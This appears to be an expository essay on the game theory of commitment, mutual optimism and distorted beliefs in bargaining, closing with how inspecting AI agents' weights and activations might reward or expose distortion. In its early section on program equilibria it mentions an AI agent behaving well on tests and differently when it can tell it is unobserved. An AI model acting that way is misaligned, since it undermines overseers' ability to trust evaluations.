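In some ways, AI agents are better placed than people to make commitments. Their developers can copy them and publish their code, and programs called smart contracts can already read each other's code on the Ethereum blockchain. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, suggests that an AI could commit itself by deploying a subagent that must follow instructions others can audit. Like Ann with her manager, the AI could keep its own beliefs accurate and limit the commitment to one negotiation.

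But current AI agents are very different from the short programs in Tennenholtz's theory, because most of their behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, together with whatever instructions they receive. Two agents with identical weights can act differently if their instructions differ, and nobody can yet prove that such a system will cooperate. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), language models read an opponent's code and infer what it will do. This is more practical than a formal proof, but the inference can be wrong, so it doesn't protect an agent from exploitation as DupocBot's proofs do.

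Duclaux and colleagues study players who see only part of each other's programs. Suppose Ann can always replace her program with one that looks the same to Bob but acts differently, and Bob can do the same. Their commitments are then useless, and the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which neither player picks a program at random, are just the game's ordinary pure Nash equilibria. Testing an agent may not solve this problem, because the agent can behave well on tests and differently whenever it can tell it isn't being tested. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged through simulated selection.

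Even if Bob can read all of Ann's code, in practice he still needs to know that this is the code that will run, and that Ann's developer won't replace it after Bob responds. A developer who can update an agent at any time is in the same position as the responder who can cancel his delegate's contract.

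## The view that distortion defeats itself when both sides do it

Most of the mistaken players discussed so far have faced accurate opponents. When both owners in the two-firm example overestimated demand, they lost profit but could still sell what they made. Bargainers can do worse, because if both expect too much from a fight, there may be no settlement that both will accept, and they then fight over something they could have shared.

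### When no settlement is good enough

Suppose Ann and Bob are disputing a piece of land worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and both pay a cost whether they win or lose. Ann puts her chance of winning at *pA* and her cost at *cA*, so she expects *pA* − *cA* from a fight and won't settle for less. Bob won't settle for less than *pB* − *cB*. A settlement can't hand out more than 1 in total, so the bargaining range contains at least one deal only if

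*pA* + *pB* ≤ 1 + *cA* + *cB*

If Ann and Bob agree about the odds, their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1, and the costs of fighting leave room for a deal. If the estimates add up to more than 1, they can't both be right, and political scientists usually call this *mutual optimism*. A little mutual optimism doesn't prevent a deal, because the costs of fighting outweigh it.

The next table assumes that a fight costs each of them 0.1, so the limit is 1.2. It also assumes that they are in fact evenly matched, that each knows what the other believes, and that they settle in the middle of whatever range is left.

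| Ann's estimate | Bob's estimate | Least Ann will take | Most Bob will give | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 (fight) | 0.4 (fight) |

In the second row, Ann's optimism raises the smallest share she will accept to 0.5, up from 0.4, so Bob has to give her more. In the third row Bob is optimistic too, but their estimates add up to 1.15 and a deal is still possible. In the last row the estimates add up to 1.3. Ann insists on 0.6 and Bob won't go above 0.5, so the same kind of error that won Ann a larger share now leads to a fight.

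Economists have long used this condition to explain why some lawsuits go to trial. In the legal version given in *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010), the parties go to court if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of it by more than their combined legal costs divided by the sum at stake. If 100,000 is at stake and each side's costs are 10,000, the plaintiff's estimate must be more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

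An error that ruins deals when both sides make it won't necessarily die out. Suppose some people judge their chances correctly and others overrate them by 0.15. Under the same assumptions, the payoffs are:

| | Bob is accurate | Bob overrates his chances |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is accurate | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.425, 0.575 |
| Ann overrates her chances | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.4, 0.4 |

The two firms were in a prisoner's dilemma, but this game is Chicken, because optimism does better against an accurate opponent and accuracy does better against an optimist. If people meet in random pairs and the more successful type spreads, the population settles at three-quarters optimistic. About 56% of meetings then end in a fight, and everyone averages 0.444 instead of 0.5.

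If errors of any size are possible, a less wasteful outcome is also stable, in which everybody overrates their chances by exactly 0.1. Each pair then settles for half the land. Somebody more optimistic would always fight and get 0.4, while somebody less optimistic would get less than half. But every pair is then exactly at the limit for settling. If each side lost 0.09 in a fight instead of 0.1, the limit would drop to 1.18 and every pair would fight. The same problem arises without false beliefs when two sides bind themselves to incompatible demands.

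### The motorcyclist and the judge

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their co-authors tested whether this kind of optimism stops people from settling. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes their 1995 experiment. Two participants play the plaintiff and defendant in a case where a motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, and each knows the other has too. They guess what a Texas judge awarded after reading the same material, and earn a bonus if they come close. Then they have 30 minutes to settle. Each five-minute period without agreement costs both sides $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applies.

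*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in experiments of this kind, plaintiffs' average guess was almost twice defendants'. Experimenters assigned roles at random and gave both sides the same information, so the difference must come from the role itself. The bonus also makes it unlikely that the guesses were bluffs.

Stubborn people might be prone to both biased guesses and failed talks, so a link between the two doesn't prove that the bias caused the failure. In the 1995 experiment, therefore, some people learned which side they were on before they read the case, while others learned it only after they had read the case and made their guesses, just before negotiating. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often, which suggests that people slant evidence as they take it in and find it harder to slant an estimate they have already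 formed.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People again settled less often when they knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller, and in a Bayesian analysis that included the new data, no effect was more likely than an effect. They still count the replication as a success because the results pointed the same way. A safer conclusion is that people in these roles are clearly biased, but how many deals the bias prevents is less certain.

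The 1997 experiment tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students. In some pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

| | Ordinary instructions (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that never settled | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

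This is a large improvement, but the counts are small, with nine failures in one group and one in the other. The instructions also said that judges' rulings often disappoint people who haven't thought about the weaknesses in their own case, which some students may have taken as a hint to compromise.

Simply telling people about the bias did not help. They expected their opponents to show it but thought that they were immune. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found something similar among 391 law students who argued a mock Supreme Court case. More than half of those who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had represented the other side. Most had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. Reminding them to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.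 The survey was anonymous and took place after the argument, so the students had nobody to impress. They seem to have believed their distorted predictions, but nothing suggests that they did so because it would help them bargain.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) links biased ideas of fairness to teacher strikes in Pennsylvania. Autor points out that this evidence did not come from an experiment, and that the unions and school boards surveyed may have answered strategically.

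The bargaining-range condition doesn't fully explain the failures in the motorcycle case either. Among the ten pairs that never settled, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by $41,800 on average. But at the start, each pair faced at least $50,000 in fees if they left the decision to the judge, so a typical pair that failed could have found a deal then that both sides preferred to waiting. By the last period they had already incurred those fees, and any disagreement about the award could rule out a deal. A theory of why they didn't settle earlier has to include what each side hoped to gain by waiting.

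### Why optimists may agree at once

Yildiz proves in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* that people who are too optimistic about what they will get later may still accept a reasonable offer today, if their optimism lasts and the negotiation is long.

Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a dollar that shrinks by 10% after every round without a deal. In each round, one makes an offer, and the other accepts or refuses it. Neither knows who will make the later offers, but Ann is convinced that she will, and Bob is convinced that he will. Both know about this disagreement, and neither will ever change their mind.

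In the last round, anyone who refuses an offer gets nothing, so the person making the offer can keep the whole dollar. If there are seven rounds, waiting for the last one seems to each of them to be worth 0.9⁶ of a dollar, or about 53 cents. They would need 106 cents between them to agree now, so they wait, and by the time they settle, nearly half the dollar is gone.

With eight rounds, each side thinks waiting for the last one is worth only 48 cents. Together they need 96 cents, which is less than the full dollar, so they agree immediately. With nine rounds, both can see that they would agree in the second. Whoever made the offer in that round would give up 48% of the remaining 90 cents and keep 52%, or 47 cents. Each expects to be the one making the offer, but together they need only 94 cents, so they again agree immediately. The same is true of any longer negotiation.

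The general argument works backwards in the same way. Let *δ* be the fraction of the prize that survives each round, which is 0.9 here. Let *y* be the level of optimism, meaning the amount by which the two players' estimates of their chances of making an offer add up to more than 1. If *S* is the total that the players expect to get in one round, as a multiple of the prize in that round, they agree in the round before it whenever *δS* is at most 1. The total they expect in that earlier round is then

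1 + *y*(1 − *δS*)

The part in brackets is what a player gains by making the offer. If *S* is between 1 and 1/*δ*, the new total is between 1 and 2 − *δ*, which is never more than 1/*δ*. So if the players would agree in one round, they would also agree in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Less formally, Ann can't hope to gain much by waiting, because Bob will be just as stubborn tomorrow as he is today.

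This result is about optimism over the terms of a future agreement. If Ann is optimistic about what a court or a war would give her without an agreement, she may prefer to wait for that, however stubborn Bob is. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Ann and Bob will settle when they put their chances of winning the land at 0.7 and 0.6. The motorcycle experiment doesn't refute the theorem either, because the participants faced both a judge and a nearby deadline.

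The theorem also assumes that people don't expect each other to learn much. *Waiting to Persuade*, a second paper by Yildiz, lets players revise their estimates as they see who gets to make the offers. If Ann is sure she has the stronger position, she expects Bob to learn this over the next few rounds and then accept her terms. Bob likewise expects Ann to learn that his position is stronger and accept his. If they are patient enough, both wait. They settle once their learning has slowed down, which happens long before their estimates agree.

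Firm beliefs remove this reason for delay. Suppose the prize shrinks by 1% a round and the two estimates initially add up to 1.5. Yildiz shows that the players will agree at once if their optimism falls by no more than about 0.01 from the second round to the third. If their beliefs are as firm as 50 rounds of experience would justify, their optimism falls by 0.009, so they don't wait. If their beliefs are only as firm as ten rounds would justify, it falls by 0.038, and they may well wait. However optimistic the players are, sufficiently firm beliefs make them agree immediately.

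In his later survey, Yildiz puts the possible waste at about half of the prize when people wait for a deadline and about 17% when they wait to persuade each other. Ortner (2012) shows in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining* that a changing prize can also cause delay. Suppose a prize is worth 0.84 today and has an even chance each round of growing to 1 permanently, while delay again costs 10% a round. A single owner would take the 0.84, because waiting is worth only 0.82. But if Ann and Bob are each certain that they will make the next offer, each values waiting at 0.43. Those values add up to 0.86, which is more than 0.84, so they wait when they should agree now. Ortner finds that this kind of waste disappears as the time between offers shrinks towards zero.

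### Whether a willing opponent should be a warning

Persistent optimism about how a fight would go can still cause one. But if Bob is willing to fight, he may know something that should worry Ann. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that between rational opponents, this inference is enough to prevent war.

They illustrate it with a dice game. Ann and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, neither pays anything. A 4 looks good enough to play, since it beats three numbers and loses to only two. But Bob reasons the same way and plays only with a 4 or higher, so Ann's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can at best tie as well. That leaves only 6s, and two 6s would tie and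 cost both players the fee, so they never play.

The proof for war has the same structure. Averaged over all the situations in which the two countries would fight, their chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares under a settlement. Because fighting is also costly, they can't both expect to do better by fighting once each takes into account that the other is willing. In terms of the bargaining range, *pA* + *pB* may exceed the limit while each side considers only its own secret information, but not after each draws the right conclusion from the other's choice.

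The theorem needs three main assumptions. The countries must start from a *common prior*, meaning they would give the same odds if neither had any private information. It must be common knowledge between them that they are about to fight. And either side must be able, right up to the last moment, to choose a settlement whose terms don't depend on which of them backed down.

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object to the last of these because it lets one country impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their model, one side makes a single offer, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Suppose Bob wins a war 70% of the time if he is strong and 40% of the time if he is weak, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Ann thinks he is equally likely to be strong or weak. An offer of 0.6 would satisfy him for certain and leave her with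 0.4. An offer of 0.3 would satisfy him only if he is weak. It gives Ann 0.7 if he accepts and 0.2 if he fights, or 0.45 on average, so she makes the lower offer, and war follows half the time. She would offer 0.6 only if she thought he was more than 60% likely to be strong.

Both are rational here, and Ann has no false belief about the odds. Fey and Ramsay reply that this isn't really war through mutual optimism. Ann learns from Bob's refusal that he is strong, and she would now gladly offer him 0.6, but the model's rules don't allow it. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if Bob could have any of three levels of strength, a refusal might leave Ann hopeful enough to try another low offer. They add that if she could always reopen talks and prevent a war, she would never need to concede anything, because Bob could never carry out his threat.

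Slantchev and Tarar have the stronger argument here, since countries can often attack without their opponents' consent. But their example also undermines the idea that inflated estimates cause wars. Ann puts her own chance of winning at 0.45, and a strong Bob puts his at 0.7. These add up to 1.15, within the limit of 1.2, so there was a deal that both would have preferred to fighting. They missed it because Ann was trying to get a better one.

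Fey and Ramsay (2011) take up this argument in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, where they now let either side start a war and count bargainers as mutually optimistic only if the bargaining range is empty. In a wide class of models, either war or mutual optimism can occur without the other. When the terms of peace are fixed in advance, one optimistic side is enough to create some risk of war. They compare this to the light in an office shared by two students, which may often be on when both are in, though either can switch it on alone.

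Better information doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), one country makes an offer to a second, which can spend resources to find out its own strength without the first knowing whether it has done so. If learning takes too many resources, the second country stays ignorant and there is peace, but if it takes few, the country always learns and there may be war. The risk of war is greatest when learning takes a moderate amount, because the first country then doesn't know whether its opponent is informed. In some cases the first country makes a low offer that only an informed opponent would ever accept, and an uninformed one goes to war.

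### Beliefs that evidence cannot change

Someone could deliberately make a negotiator, human or artificial, overestimate its chances no matter what evidence it sees. Whether this causes a breakdown depends on the kind of negotiation.

In a long negotiation over terms, with no court or war to wait for, rigid beliefs should help the two sides agree. Bob won't delay in the hope of persuading Ann if he knows he can't. His own optimism also does less harm, because he knows he can't win much from her later. This requires the rigidity to be common knowledge. Yildiz notes that a player's payoff rises with her own optimism, so if beliefs were hidden, players would try to build a reputation for optimism, which he expects would cause delays.

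If the two sides can fight, a rigid belief may remove the safeguard that Fey and Ramsay describe. They prove that peace survives even if both sides overlook some unwelcome information, as long as they start from a common prior and never rule out the truth. A built-in false estimate breaks the common prior, because Ann's confidence isn't based on any information. Fey and Ramsay accept that sides with different priors may go to war. If Ann is certain from the start that she is stronger, Bob's willingness to fight only convinces her that he is deluded. Slantchev and Tarar describe such a person as quite willing to fight to teach the other side a lesson.

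If Bob knows that Ann's confidence is built in, he learns nothing from it about her strength. He can still believe that they are evenly matched and give her more of the land, because he knows that she will fight if he doesn't. Suppose fighting costs each side 0.1. If Ann's estimate of her chance of winning is fixed at 0.6, she gets 0.55 of the land from an accurate Bob, and she can still reach a deal with a Bob who puts his own chances at 0.55. If it is fixed at 0.7, she gets 0.6 from an accurate Bob but ends up fighting any Bob who overrates himself even slightly and won't change his mind. Asking her to list the weaknesses of her case wouldn't help, because that remedy works by changing people's minds and her estimate is fixed.

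Whoever sets Ann's belief therefore has to guess how damaging a fight will be and how stubborn her opponents will be. Under a contract or a program, she could demand 0.6 from a flexible opponent and accept 0.5 from a stubborn one. With a single fixed estimate of her chances, she can't adjust her demand this way, and if she meets someone who also puts their own chances at 0.7, they will fight every time.

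## Does the advantage survive when others cannot see what an agent believes?

A bargainer who overestimates her chances in a fight gets better terms only if her opponent knows what she believes. The same is true of Ann's firm in the market where the price is 12 minus total output. When Bob knew that she mistook the 12 for 15, her profit rose from 16 to 18. If he can't see her error, he still sells 4 while she sells 5.5, and she earns 13.75, less than the 16 she would earn without the error.

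Often Bob will find out some of the time. Suppose he learns of Ann's error with probability *q*, and she can tell when he has. An error of size *τ* then changes her average profit by

*q*(4*τ*/3 − 2*τ*²/9) − (1 − *q*)*τ*²/4

An error of 3 helps Ann only if *q* is above 0.53. A small enough error helps her whenever *q* is above zero, because as the error shrinks, its harm falls faster than its benefit. But the gain can be tiny. If Bob finds out one time in ten, Ann's best error is about 0.27, and it raises her payoff by less than 0.02.

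### Full, zero and partial observation

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya modelled a population whose members meet in random pairs to play a game with a limited number of actions. Members can have any preferences, and each sees the other's with a fixed probability. An outcome is stable if no small group of newcomers with different preferences can earn more than the existing members.

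If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that people couldn't all earn more by all behaving in some other way. To see why, suppose each firm can produce only 3 or 4. Two firms that produce 4 earn 16 each, and two that produce 3 earn 18 each. If one produces 4 and the other 3, the first earns 20 and the second 15. At first everyone produces 4. Then a few owners arrive who don't care about profit and are equally happy with any output. They can produce 4 when they meet ordinary owners, earning 16, and 3 when they meet each other, earning 18, so they spread through what economists call the *secret handshake*.

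If nobody can see anybody's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the real game. Suppose a shared distortion leads everyone to produce 4.8. A newcomer who cares only about real profit will produce 3.6, the best reply. The others can't tell that she is different, so they treat her the same as everyone else, and she earns more than they do. Dekel and colleagues also show that every *strict* Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who alone changes strategy does worse, is stable under these conditions.

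Two papers from 2001 had supported the same conclusion. According to Gamba's *On the Evolution of Preferences* (2011), Ely and Yilankaya found that stable outcomes must be Nash equilibria when preferences are hidden, and Ok and Vega-Redondo found that selection then favours preferences that match real payoffs. The Nash result restricts only behaviour, so a distortion that doesn't affect behaviour can persist, such as a blind belief that happens to be true.

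For outcomes in which nobody randomises, Dekel and colleagues find that both conclusions mostly hold when the chance of seeing others' preferences changes slightly. Stable outcomes are still efficient when people almost always see each other's preferences, and they are still Nash equilibria when people almost never do. However, an inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable when preferences are completely hidden may become unstable once there is any chance of seeing them.

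The handshake explains this too. Suppose each of the indifferent owners has a probability *p* of recognising another, independently of whether the other recognises her, and produces 3 only when she does. When two of them meet, each earns on average

16(1 − *p*)² + 35*p*(1 − *p*) + 18*p*² = 16 + 3*p* − *p*²

This is more than 16 however small *p* is, and they lose nothing against ordinary owners. It works because the two firms earn more in total even when only one of them holds back. In other games a one-sided handshake does serious harm. Suppose two people earn 2 each by using an old standard, 3 each by using a new one, and nothing when their standards differ. The newcomers then gain only if *p* is above 0.8.

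The exception also requires recognition to be reliable when it happens. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if the signal about an opponent's preferences is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, however often people receive it. Suppose 55% of the indifferent owners and 45% of ordinary owners wear a certain hat. While the newcomers are rare, nearly every hat they see belongs to an ordinary owner, and each time they respond by producing 3, they earn 15 instead of 16.

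### Whether the results conflict

Heifetz and colleagues claim that distortion can survive when people observe it imperfectly, which seems to contradict the finding that rarely seen preferences lead to Nash equilibria. For firms like Ann's and Bob's, they calculate that if two owners see each other's errors with probability *q*, and otherwise know only how common each error is, everyone ends up overestimating the intercept by 24*q*/(9 + *q*), which is zero only when *q* is zero.

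Heller and Winter extend their theory of biased beliefs in a similar way, using the probability that a player notices an opponent's new distortion. In one of their examples, a stubborn owner has a fixed belief about how much her rival sells, while the rival's beliefs are accurate. With the numbers used here and a probability of one half, she believes he sells 2.4 when he sells 3.6, so she sells 4.8. A more extreme belief would move her sales closer to 6, the amount a Stackelberg leader sells, but her rival would fail to notice the change half the time.

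| Probability of observation | Error when both owners can be wrong | What each then earns | What a stubborn owner earns from an accurate rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 13.96 | 17.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 15.63 | 16.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

These results differ from those of Dekel and colleagues mainly because the firms can adjust their output by any amount, so a slight error still helps Ann even when Bob rarely notices it. With only a few possible actions, a slight error usually changes nothing, and a large one is too risky unless Bob is likely to notice it. For example, if each firm could produce only 3, 4 or 6, Ann would earn 18 by producing 6 if Bob knew about it and 12 if he didn't. To benefit, she would need him to know more than two thirds of the time.

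Under full observation, the models' results differ because they allow different distortions. Owners who can be wrong only about the intercept end up producing too much and earning 11.52. If any preference can arise, the handshake would break up that outcome. In all these models, a distortion can't earn its holder anything by influencing her rival when the rival can't observe it.

The evidence is weaker for cases where others see an agent's beliefs imperfectly. Heifetz and colleagues proved their general theorem only for preferences that everyone can see. For imperfect observation, they rely on this one example, which avoids the usual problem of multiple equilibria. In a second version of it, each owner sees the other's error plus some random noise. Distortion survives again, but the noise must have a maximum size. If the noise never exceeds 1, someone with an error of 0.1 will occasionally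 give a reading of 1.05, which an accurate person never could. Such a reading is rare but conclusive, like the reliable handshake, so the result doesn't contradict Pardo.

The results in Heller and Winter's extension also differ in how much observation they require. The finding about wishful thinking holds for any probability of observation, but the proof that a wide range of distorted outcomes can last requires a probability close to 1.

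### Mimics

So far Ann has had no control over whether her error is visible. But if Bob gives way to people who seem overconfident, people with accurate beliefs have a reason to pretend to be overconfident.

Suppose anyone can fake optimism without effort. A bluffer convinces Bob that she overestimates demand by 3, and he cuts his output to 3. A sincere optimist would now sell 6 and earn 18, but the bluffer knows the real demand, so she sells 4.5 and earns 20.25. Bluffers therefore multiply faster than sincere optimists, until Bob can no longer infer anything from confidence and goes back to selling 4. The remaining optimists then earn 13.75 and die out. Heifetz and colleagues attribute this argument to Daron Acemoglu and Muhamet Yildiz, and accept it for signals that take no effort to send.

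Their reply is that some signals are hard to fake. They borrow an idea from the economist Robert Frank, who argued that blushing, quick breathing and tense muscles reveal emotion because they are automatic. Someone who could control them would lie more successfully, but might react too slowly to a predator. In their model, each owner has a real error and an apparent one, and both evolve. An owner whose apparent error differs from her real one pays *c* times the square of the difference. With the two firms' numbers, the population settles here:

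| Cost of faking, *c* | Error that owners seem to make | Error that they really make |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.41 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 2.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.66 | 0.10 |

Owners look about equally overconfident in every row, but the easier it is to fake overconfidence, the less of it is sincere. The exaggeration fools no one, because everyone knows how much owners exaggerate and allows for it. But an owner who stopped exaggerating would seem less confident than she was. Selection therefore favours sincere false beliefs only to the extent that they are hard to fake.

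This leaves open why faking should carry a large penalty. Larry Samuelson complained in 2001 that models of evolving preferences depended on observable preferences, and asked for observability to be "endogenously determined within the model", meaning that the process that produces the preferences should also explain why others can see them. Ten years later, he and Arthur Robson wrote that the approach leads to "no new results" when preferences are hidden, and suggested letting signals and people's reactions to them evolve as well. Heifetz and colleagues let signals evolve, but they choose the penalty for faking rather than deriving it from the model, and the table shows how much the results depend on that choice.

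Repeated meetings are another possible explanation, since Bob can learn to predict what Ann will do without seeing what she believes. But an accurate owner who always sells 6 to protect her reputation has the same record as a mistaken one. To tell them apart, Bob would need to see how they decide, which for an AI system might mean reading its internals.

### Players who ignore what they see

A distorted player also gains nothing from an opponent who sees the distortion but doesn't respond to it. Most models of evolving preferences exclude such opponents by assuming that everyone responds to what they know about each other. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, includes them.

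The players are altruistic or spiteful, meaning they add some multiple of the other player's payoff to their own or subtract it. If everyone responds to everyone else's preferences, the only stable owner in the two-firm market is one who counts a third of her rival's profit as a loss. Two such owners produce 4.5 each and earn 13.5 each. Against an accurate owner who responds to her preferences, a spiteful owner earns 17.28. But against an owner who produces 4 regardless of her preferences, she produces 4.67 and earns 15.56, less than the 16 she would earn without spite.

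When DiGiovanni and colleagues allow players who always take the same action, spite is no longer the only candidate, because always producing 4 is equally stable. Both are *neutrally stable*, meaning that some rare newcomers do equally well and may accumulate by chance. Neither is *evolutionarily stable*, which would require selection to drive out every rare newcomer.

Working out a reply to each opponent also takes more brainpower than always doing the same thing, and this reduces a player's payoff. In a population of spiteful owners, somebody who always produces 4.5 earns the same 13.5 without that penalty, so her strategy spreads. But spite is useless against people who don't respond to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in a single game, any such penalty, however small, leaves one evolutionarily stable strategy, which is to play the ordinary Nash equilibrium action every time.

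The result can reverse when people play many different games, because someone who relies on fixed actions may need to learn one for each game, while someone with a single attitude towards others can apply it to all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten players who faced two games, one in which each player's action could harm the other and one in which it could help. They penalized players for every separate action or attitude they had to learn. Without a penalty, most populations played the Nash equilibrium of each game. With a penalty of 0.0015, every population settled on a single altruistic or spiteful attitude. When nine in ten games were the harmful kind, this left players with nearly the lowest total payoffs in the experiment.

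That charge is only about 1% of what a player earns in equilibrium in the harmful game. But it is 150 times the charge they assumed for working out replies, and they admit that the ratio may look unrealistically large. The simulations show that distorted preferences can return under such charges, but not how often charges of the right size occur in practice.

Complexity costs also weaken the secret handshake, which requires a player to recognise her own kind and behave differently with them. Suppose this ability lowers her payoff by 0.01 per meeting. Two handshakers who meet each get 2 more than ordinary owners do, so the ability is worth having only if handshakers make up more than 0.5% of the population. A smaller group fails to spread, and the inefficient equilibrium survives. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that AI agents trained together by trial and reward may also develop altruism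 or spite, because training often favours simple rules. This applies only if the agents' tasks fit the model, which assumes that players can see each other's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that players often have reasons to fake them.

### From preferences to beliefs

Most of these theorems concern what people want, but many also apply to what people believe, because a false belief can have the same effects as an unusual taste, as in the earlier example of Ann, who loved selling. An owner who counts a third of her rival's profit as a loss responds to his output as if she cared only about her own profit but saw only two thirds of what he sold. If he sells *y*, she sells 6 − *y*/3 in either case. Heller and Winter show formally that, when people can recognise newcomers, the strictest version of their equilibrium is equivalent to Dekel and colleagues' stability condition,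 with beliefs in place of preferences.

The efficiency theorem carries over less well, because it needs newcomers who are indifferent between all their options. Exactly one output looks most profitable to Ann, whatever she believes about Bob's output. If the only choices are 3 and 4, she earns more from 4 whichever he picks, so no false belief about him would make her produce 3. People who are wrong only about each other can therefore remain in outcomes that people with strange enough preferences would leave. A false belief about the market could make Ann indifferent, but she would have to think that every output earned the same, and she would soon learn from her accounts that this was wrong.

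He and Libgober found that the result for hidden distortions carries over, provided people correctly predict how others behave on average. Gamba thinks this condition is too strong, because people learn only from what happens to them. She shows what can go wrong in a short version of the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass.

If Ann stops at once, she gets 1 and Bob gets nothing. If she passes, Bob can stop, which gives him 2 and her nothing. If he passes too, Ann chooses either 3 for herself and 1 for him, or 2 for herself and 4 for him. Altruists, who want the largest total, always pass and then choose the second division. Selfish players expect the worst of others, so they stop whenever they can and never find out how an altruist would have treated them.

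Nobody can see who is an altruist. If altruists make up a share *s* of the population and everyone plays both roles equally often, altruists average 3*s* and selfish players average ½ + *s*. Altruists therefore earn more once they exceed a quarter of the population. They gain because selfish players hold a false belief that costs them money and that they never test, not because altruists influence anybody. A selfish player who learned the truth would earn more than either group, by passing in Bob's role and, once altruists were common enough, passing in Ann's role and then keeping the 3.

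## Would inspecting AI systems reward real distortion or expose it?

Bob usually has to guess what Ann believes from outward signs, such as a blush or a steady hand, and she may be able to fake them. An AI agent might be easier to read. Anyone with access to it can copy its *weights*, the numbers set during training, and record its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, suggest that computer systems could be much better than people at making their internal workings readable to others.

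One worry is that inspection would reward real overconfidence. If Bob can look inside Ann's agent, the agent gains nothing by pretending to be sure of itself, and only an agent that really is overconfident will win the concessions that overconfidence brings. But the same access might let an agent with accurate beliefs prove that it won't back down, and then it would have no use for overconfidence. Which happens depends on *inspectability*, the degree to which an outsider can read an AI system's beliefs or decision rule from its code, weights or activations.

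Chicken shows why it matters which of these Bob can read. As before, the drivers get 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose an AI agent drives Ann's car, and Bob has to choose just before it does. If he knows that the agent is accurate and flexible, he goes straight, it swerves, and it gets 1. To do better, it has to convince him that it will go straight whatever he does.

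### If Bob can read nothing

The agent announces that drivers like Bob always give way. It may believe this or be bluffing, and Bob gets 1 by giving way in either case. If he goes straight, he gets 4 if the agent is bluffing, because it swerves at the last moment, and 0 if it believes its claim, because it doesn't swerve. He should therefore give way only if he is at least three-quarters sure that the agent believes its claim.

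If Bob gives way, the bluffer and the believer both get 4. If he doesn't, the bluffer gets 1 and the believer gets 0. The believer never does better than the bluffer and sometimes does worse, so selection wouldn't favour the false belief. Once bluffers make up more than a quarter of the agents that make this announcement, Bob should ignore it.

### If Bob can read beliefs but not the decision rule

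Now a bluff fails, because Bob can see that the agent doesn't believe what it says. He goes straight and the bluffer gets 1. An accurate agent with a hidden rule never to swerve does worse. Bob sees its accurate beliefs, assumes it will do the sensible thing and goes straight, and they crash. Only an agent that actually believes Bob will swerve gets 4, so here the worrying argument is right.

The spread of delusion leaves the whole population worse off. Suppose agents that can read each other's beliefs meet in random pairs, and each is equally likely to choose first. Two accurate agents avoid a crash and average 2.5 each. When a deluded agent meets an accurate one, the deluded agent gets 4 and the accurate one gets 1. Two deluded agents crash. If the more successful kind spreads, the population settles at 60% deluded, where 36% of meetings end in a crash and both kinds average 1.6.

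This case requires Bob to assume that the agent acts on its beliefs, since he can't see its decision rule. He also has to know that the agent would keep believing he will swerve even if it saw him going straight. He can't learn this from what the agent believes at one moment, because an accurate agent may also expect him to swerve when he is about to.

### If Bob can read the whole decision rule

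An accurate agent can now carry an instruction to go straight whatever Bob does. Bob reads the instruction and gives way, so the agent gets 4, the same as a deluded agent would. Because Bob responds to what an agent will do, he treats agents that would act alike the same way, and the deluded agent gets no advantage from its false belief.

| What Bob can read | Bluffing agent | Deluded agent | Accurate agent with a rule never to swerve |
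|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 if he is convinced, 1 if not | 4 if he is convinced, 0 if not | 4 if he is convinced, 0 if not |
| Beliefs only | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| The whole rule | 1 | 4 | 4 |

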